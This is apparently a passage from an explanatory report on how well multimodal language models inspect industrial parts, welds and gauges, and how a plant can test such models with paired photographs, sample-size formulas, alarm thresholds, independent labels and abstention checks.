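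Each score is based on about 820 questions, so changes of one or two points could be chance, but the large losses are too big for that. With blurred or darkened pictures, the reference image still raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 8.9 points and lowered InternVL2-4B's by 13.7, so poor picture quality didn't make the reference image more useful for every model.

Arunan and colleagues take the improvement from InternVL2 to InternVL3.5 as a sign that a model's design matters. Newer versions seem better at comparing pictures, but neither a newer design nor a larger size guarantees improvement. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse when given a reference image, while the smaller Qwen3-VL model gained the most of any model. A model may confuse the two pictures, or mistake a difference in position or lighting for a defect.

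The same happened in FORGE. Showing the models three pictures of correct assemblies raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the assembly photographs from 58.1% to 70.6%, nearly as much as the solved examples did. But it lowered the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39.6% to 32.3%.

Choosing a similar-looking reference does help AD-Copilot, the specialized inspection model. Its average on MMAD was 79.2% without a reference image, 82.3% with a randomly chosen one and 83.4% with the one that looked most like the part under inspection. Visual similarity is the right criterion here because the reference is known to show a part without defects. The closer its angle and lighting are to those of the test picture, the more likely any remaining difference is a defect. In WeldPrompt, however, a close match could hide the difference that mattered.

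More reference images don't necessarily help. A version of AD-Copilot without extended reasoning averaged 78.7% with one reference image and 76.7% with eight, perhaps because its training always used one. A plant can check whether reference images help its own model by running the same test pictures with no reference, with one, and with several.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred or thousand examples

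Jian and colleagues used FORGE to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 8,337 examples with cup head screws, then tested it on nuts, each shown from three sides. In this experiment, which used computer renderings rather than photographs, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 53.8%. That was the largest relative improvement they reported (90.8%), and it brought accuracy close to the 54.4% scored by a model 78 times larger.

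The improvement came entirely from the correct batches. After training, the model recognized 86 of the 115 correct batches, up from 28. It handled only 19 of the 80 batches with a nut of the wrong size correctly, down from 27, so the training made it worse for a plant that wants to catch wrong parts. A program that approved every batch would have scored 59.0%, more than the fine-tuned model. Jian and colleagues suggest balancing the cases or weighting errors differently in future training.

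Training the model on 627 photographs of metal and plastic expansion screws raised its accuracy on photographs of clamping fixtures for machine tools from 24.0% to 30.5%. Accuracy improved both for parts of the wrong size and for extra parts. The result is still close to chance, since random guessing scores 29.5% on FORGE's assembly photographs as a whole.

These tests were stricter than most because they used a new product, but the researchers kept the same camera and site. They also left the vision encoder unchanged during training, so the model could learn to use the encoder's vectors better, but those vectors couldn't gain finer detail. If models miss the difference between two washers because the encoder loses it, this kind of fine-tuning won't help much.

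The benefit can also be narrow, as with the specialized DialBench model, which did poorly on unfamiliar meters. Such a model may be good enough for a plant with only a dozen types of gauge, but the plant would have to add pictures and retrain the model whenever it installed a new type.

### Training on generated dials

Computer-generated pictures are attractive as training data because nobody has to label them. The software draws each dial to a set reading, and it can also vary the angle, lighting and background. Lin and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is trained to favor those that earn a reward, such as correct readings.

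The first version of the MeasureBench paper described the results as encouraging on generated pictures but less promising on real ones. The revised version instead reports a significant improvement on both, so what a model learns from generated pictures can carry over to photographs of instruments.

One team reached different conclusions in two rounds of work on the same idea, so success probably depends on details of the training. Most of the real photographs in MeasureBench are also clear, so a plant would need to check separately whether the gain holds for a dirty gauge photographed from a walkway.

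### A model built to compare parts

AD-Copilot changes the model's design as well as its training. Encoding each image separately can lose fine scratches, so Jiang and colleagues added a "comparison encoder" that compares the test image with the reference image before the language part of the model receives them.

It uses cross-attention. For a patch of the test picture with query vector q, the encoder calculates a weight for every patch j of the reference image,

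wⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

where kⱼ describes patch j and d is the length of the vectors. The weighted sum of the reference patches then shows what the good part looks like in the places most relevant to q. The encoder condenses these comparisons into 100 extra tokens and passes them to the language part along with the ordinary visual tokens, which it leaves unchanged.

The training data, Chat-AD, contains more than 620,000 samples from 327 categories of industrial product. Each sample pairs a picture with one of a good part, and the text describes the differences. The model first learned to describe changes between everyday pictures, then between industrial ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing correct answers and for drawing boxes that overlapped the real defects.

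On MMAD, this raised the average score of the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 72.2% to 82.3%. The same training without the comparison encoder reached 80.5%, so most of the gain came from the data and training. The encoder mattered more for finding defects, where F1 was 74.2 with it and 71.7 without it, slightly below the original model's 72.5.

Training evidently taught the model a lot about defects but did not make it reliable at noticing them. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points for naming the kind of defect and 16 for locating it, but by less than 3 for deciding whether there was one, from 71.1% to 74.0%. When the model had to draw a box around the defect, only 21% of its boxes overlapped enough with the correct area, up from 5%.

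Jiang and colleagues kept all of MMAD's product categories out of the industrial training data. They also tested the model on a separate benchmark of circuit boards, where its average score rose from 55.0 to 61.3, although its score for locating defects fell slightly. This is the best evidence that industrial training carries over to new products. MMAD's pictures come from different datasets than the training pictures, so the cameras probably differed too. But MMAD's pictures are still mostly clean inspection pictures, so the tests provide little evidence of how the model would do on photographs a welder takes with a phone.

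Training took about 2,400 GPU hours. The close-up method brought Qwen3-VL-8B almost as far on the same benchmark with no training. The two methods started from different models, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it makes sense for a plant to try close-ups first. Nobody seems to have combined both.

### Bigger industrial datasets

If models do badly on faults that are rare online, one solution is to collect more pictures of them. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (Ni, Chen and Yang, 2025) describes IMDD-1M, a collection of 1.24 million images that covers 421 types of defect in 63 product categories. The images come with descriptions that average 42 words.

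The dataset's total overstates how many photographs of parts it contains. About 65% of the images (811,457) come from a single set of wafer maps, which are charts of where chips on a silicon wafer failed their tests. Almost 10% show concrete, walls and decks. Every image is 512 pixels square, so a half-millimeter pore would be only about 1.3 pixels across in an image covering an area 200 mm wide. Defects appear in 77% of the images, whereas a decent production line makes mostly good parts. A model trained on that mix could learn to expect faults too often unless developers rebalance the data.

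Ni and colleagues used the collection to train a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise, and then adapted it to find and classify defects. Because the model isn't a multimodal language model, the results don't show how the data would affect one. With 200 labeled samples per class, the adapted model reached 74.6% on a standard measure of defect detection, compared with 78.3% for a conventional detector. The adapted model classified defects with an average accuracy of 96.7% on four datasets, but at least three of those were also in the training collection. The researchers leave adaptation to unfamiliar industrial settings for future work.

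Even 200 samples can be hard to get. Ni and colleagues give an example of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 products. At that rate, a plant would have to make about two million products to collect 200 samples.

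## How should a model be tested before a plant relies on it?

A plant should photograph the same labeled parts under good and bad conditions and compare the model's answers part by part. This separates the effect of the conditions from differences between parts. The plant should also work out how many alarms would be false at its own defect rate, which is usually far lower than the rate in a test set.

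### The same parts under different conditions

The welding study couldn't isolate capture conditions because its web and shop-floor pictures showed different welds. A plant can avoid this problem by photographing each test part five times:

1. in a standard setup, with even light, the camera head-on, and the part centered at a fixed distance
2. with the lamp dimmed or moved to where it would be in the workshop
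3. with the camera 40 degrees to one side
4. with the part near the edge of the frame
5. with the camera three times as far away

The camera, question, model version and image resizing stay the same. A sixth photograph repeats the standard setup to show how often answers change when the setup does not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar "null test", which compares two samples from the same model.

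The test should use the questions workers will actually ask. In an example from Arunan and colleagues, a model found frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects, but reported none when asked to confirm that there were no major defects.

For *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025), Cao, Cheng and colleagues photographed 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 lighting setups, producing 119,880 pictures. Only about 75% of the pictures of defective objects showed the defect clearly enough for a conventional detector to find it reliably. On a test limited to those defects, the best of five detectors had a ROC-AUC of 0.813, compared with 0.996 on the older MVTec AD dataset. The two datasets show different objects, so angle and lighting may not explain the whole drop. The team tested no multimodal language models and left the separate effects of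 angle and lighting to future work.

The machine vision company MVTec publishes MVTec AD 2, a dataset of more than 8,000 pictures from eight inspection tasks (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, 2025). One test set was taken under regular lighting, and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one conventional detector's score fell by 51.1% from the first set to the second. The dataset's license forbids commercial use, so a manufacturer may have to build a similar test from pictures of its own parts.

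### When poor light and a bad angle coincide

Tests that change one condition at a time can miss problems that appear only when conditions are combined. For example, a model might have the following accuracy on the same parts (the numbers are invented).

| | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|
| Good light | 90% | 86% |
| Poor light | 84% | 62% |

Poor light lowers the score by 6 points when the photograph is taken head-on and by 24 when it is taken from the side. The main effect of lighting is the average of the two, 15 points. Photographing from the side lowers the score by 4 points in good light and 22 in poor light, so the main effect of angle is 13 points.

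The interaction is the difference between the two lighting losses, 24 − 6 = 18 points. A plant that changed only one condition at a time would expect to lose 6 points to poor light and 4 to the angle, leaving 80% with both, but it would actually get 62%. This could happen if a lamp is harmless in head-on photographs but reflects into the camera in photographs taken from the side.

Trying every combination of two settings each for lighting, angle, position and distance takes 16 photographs per part. If that is too many, the plant can add the worst combination it expects in practice to the five photographs above. Detecting an interaction between these conditions also takes roughly four times as many parts as detecting a main effect of the same size.

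### How many parts the test needs

Suppose a plant wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%. It chooses 80% power, so the test would detect a real fall of that size four times out of five. It also chooses a 5% significance level, so if there were no real difference, the test would report one only 5% of the time.

With different parts in the good and bad photographs, this takes about 1,250 images in each set. One set may contain harder parts by chance, and the test needs enough images to make that unlikely to matter. With the same parts in both sets, this problem disappears. What matters then is how many answers change. If p₁₀ is the share of parts that go from right to wrong and p₀₁ the share that go the other way, the number of pairs is

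n = [1.96 √(p₁₀ + p₀₁) + 0.84 √(p₁₀ + p₀₁ − (p₁₀ − p₀₁)²)]² / (p₁₀ − p₀₁)²

Medical researchers use this formula to compare two diagnostic methods on the same patients, as in the dental trial protocol *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*. If the model's answer changes from right to wrong on 12% of parts and from wrong to right on 7%, the test needs about 590 pairs.

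| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 12% | 7% | 590 |
| 22.5% | 17.5% | 1,250 |

The first and last rows are the limits given by a formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*. In the last row, the model's answers to the two photographs of a part are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of photographs needed, but it still halves the number of parts experts have to label.

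A small pilot can estimate how many answers will change. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a medical study, used 30 cases for this and found that two models differed on 11 of them. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 22% to 54%, so a pilot of 100 parts would be safer for planning.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends analyzing differences question by question when comparing two models. For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test does this by looking only at the pairs that changed, as *TRIAGE* explains. If 71 parts went from right to wrong and 42 the other way, then

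z = (71 − 42) / √(71 + 42) = 2.7

which is above the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. Testing lighting, angle, position and distance separately gives chance four opportunities to produce a false result. Dividing the 5% level by four solves this but raises the requirement from about 590 pairs to about 845. Ten photographs of one part don't count as ten parts, because the model may make the same mistake on all of them.

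The number of defective parts limits how small a fall in performance the test can detect. To detect a fall from 75% to 70% in the share of defects caught, the plant needs about 590 defective parts. If 1% of parts are defective, 590 parts picked at random will include only about six with defects. An article from ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, gives 60 flaws as the minimum for studies that record each flaw as found or missed. With 60 defective parts, and 7% still changing from wrong to right, the test would reliably detect only falls of about 21 points or more.

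### Choosing when to raise an alarm

When defects are rare, most of a model's alarms can be false. If 1% of 10,000 parts are defective, a model that catches 90% of defects and wrongly flags 10% of good parts will raise 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones. About 8% of its alarms are then correct. Inspectors who find nothing wrong with 11 out of 12 flagged parts may stop looking carefully.

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more defects. The best setting depends on the costs:

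total cost = missed defects × cost of a miss + alarms × cost of a check

Here each check costs $5 and always gives the right answer. The error rates and costs are invented, and the totals are for 10,000 parts.

| Threshold | Defects caught | Good parts flagged | Total if a miss costs $100 | If it costs $1,000 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 30% | $15,540 | $17,340 | $35,340 |
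| Medium | 90% | 10% | $6,400 | $15,400 | $105,400 |
| High | 70% | 2% | $4,340 | $31,340 | $301,340 |

The cheapest threshold is different for each cost of a miss. Checking every part by hand, without a model, would cost $50,000. If each miss costs $10,000, using the model at the medium threshold costs more than that.

With a reliable probability for each part, the rule is to check the part if

probability of a defect > cost of a check / cost of a miss

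If checking a part costs $5 and missing a defect costs $1,000, checking saves money on average for any part with more than a 0.5% chance of being defective. A model's stated confidence may not be accurate enough to apply this threshold directly. The plant can instead ask the model for a score from 0 to 100, try several cutoffs on labeled parts, and confirm the chosen cutoff on parts it hasn't used before.

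In its guide to software that helps people find defects in X-ray images, ASTM (2021) considers a false alarm less critical than a miss, because a miss lets a bad part into service. That favors a low threshold for flagging defects, but how low depends on how much harm a missed defect would cause.

### Labels that don't come from a model

Having a model draft the labels saves time but can bias the test, because annotators may accept the model's suggestions when the evidence is unclear. Yarrabothula and colleagues audited SteelBench for this bias. They measured how much the drafts influenced the labels, checked how scores changed with the source of the labels, and compared model scores with a human score based on expert-reviewed labels. They found that scores for models from the same family as the drafting model were inflated by up to 17 percentage points.

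Suppose a model drafts labels for 100 clips and gets 60 right. If annotators overlook 10 of its 40 mistakes, those mistakes become the "correct" answers, and the same model scores 70%. Related models that make similar mistakes also gain points, while an unrelated model that gets those clips right loses points.

Annotators should therefore label parts before they see any model's answer. Ideally, they should examine the parts themselves rather than photographs, measuring the groove or cutting the weld open where they can.

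Where the label depends on judgment, at least two experts should decide independently. Raw agreement can be misleading when most parts are good. Two experts who each accept 90% of parts would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts agree on 90% of parts and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. A plant should resolve such disagreements before counting them as model errors. A third expert can decide the disputed parts, but reporting the model's score without those parts is also useful.

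### Keeping the answers away from the model

A model may have seen public test pictures and their labels during training. The pictures used in MMAD and RobustMAD, for example, have been online for years. No published study appears to have measured how much seeing them in training raises scores on industrial tests.

MVTec AD 2 offers partial protection against models training on the test data, because MVTec keeps the answers for two of the dataset's test sets private and scores submissions through a server. Anyone can download the pictures, so a model could learn what they look like but not which parts are defective. Submissions must also be maps of the defective areas, which most language models don't produce.

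New photographs of the plant's own parts are safer to test with, because a model released before the plant took them can't have trained on them. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the plant should check whether that company may train later versions on the photographs. The plant also needs to keep some parts out of these tests until the end, because if engineers rewrite the prompt after every test until the score improves, the prompt may suit the tested parts better than new ones.

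Another useful check is to run the test without the pictures. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of 4,751 general questions. Guessing accounts for some of this, since five models guessing independently on a four-option question have a 76% chance of at least one right answer. For a single model, the plant should compare the score without pictures with the score for always giving the most common answer. If the model does clearly better, the wording of the questions contains clues to the answers.

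### Asking for another photograph

If glare hides a weld, the model should ask for another picture. To check that it does, the test should include some photographs that inspectors can't judge.

Some models almost never decline to answer, even when they have no image to go on. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked models about scenes without showing them any image, and Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B answered every question. Gemma 4 declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 that involved counting. A model that declines in one task may therefore guess in another, and it is harder for a model to recognize that it should decline when a photograph is blurred than when it is missing.

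Clear instructions may help. A prompt in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tells the model not to guess if critical evidence is hidden, too small, blurred or cropped out. For inspection, the prompt could also tell the model to describe what the next photograph needs to show. "Move closer to the left end of the bead" is more useful than "I can't tell". *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) similarly scores whether a model correctly names the missing evidence.

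A model that always asks for another photograph would never pass a bad weld, but it would be useless, so the plant should count as errors both requests on clear photographs and verdicts on unreadable ones. *VB* (2026), a test of what is visible in a picture, uses a design that would work here. It makes one small change to the image, one to the text, and then both, to see whether the model's answer changes when it should. A plant could photograph a weld with and without a hand covering the pore, and check whether the model asks for another photograph when the pore is hidden.

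### What existing guidance requires

The most detailed guidance comes from ENIQ, a European network for the inspection of nuclear plants. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) covers systems trained on labeled data, not general-purpose language models, but its main recommendations carry over:

- Freeze the software before the test, so that its behavior can't change afterwards.
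- Use a blind trial with data that played no part in developing the system.
- Include especially difficult defects, among them types that were rare in the training data.
- Test the system even if it only assists a human inspector, because its answers can influence the inspector's.

A trial may require the system to find every flaw above a certain size. Even if it finds all 29 of 29 flaws, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 90% of such flaws, because a system that catches 90% would still find all 29 just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

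*Machine vision/industrial image processing* (2020), from the German engineering association VDI, gives similar guidance for cameras that sort parts into classes. It describes acceptance tests with sampling plans, but says they are unsuitable for systems that change their classification during use. ASTM's guide excludes learning systems for the same reason. A company that hosts a language model can replace it without the plant noticing, so the plant should insist on a fixed version. It should repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, camera or resizing changes.

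ENIQ also suggests tracking the false alarm rate once the system is in use, because good parts are so common that problems show up in that rate first. Suppose 1% of parts are defective. If the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 15%, inspectors see about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 parts. If the share of defects caught falls from 90% to 80%, the model misses one more defect per 1,000 parts, which may go unnoticed. But a model that starts accepting too many parts raises fewer alarms, which can look like an improvement, so inspectors also need to check a random sample of the parts it accepts.
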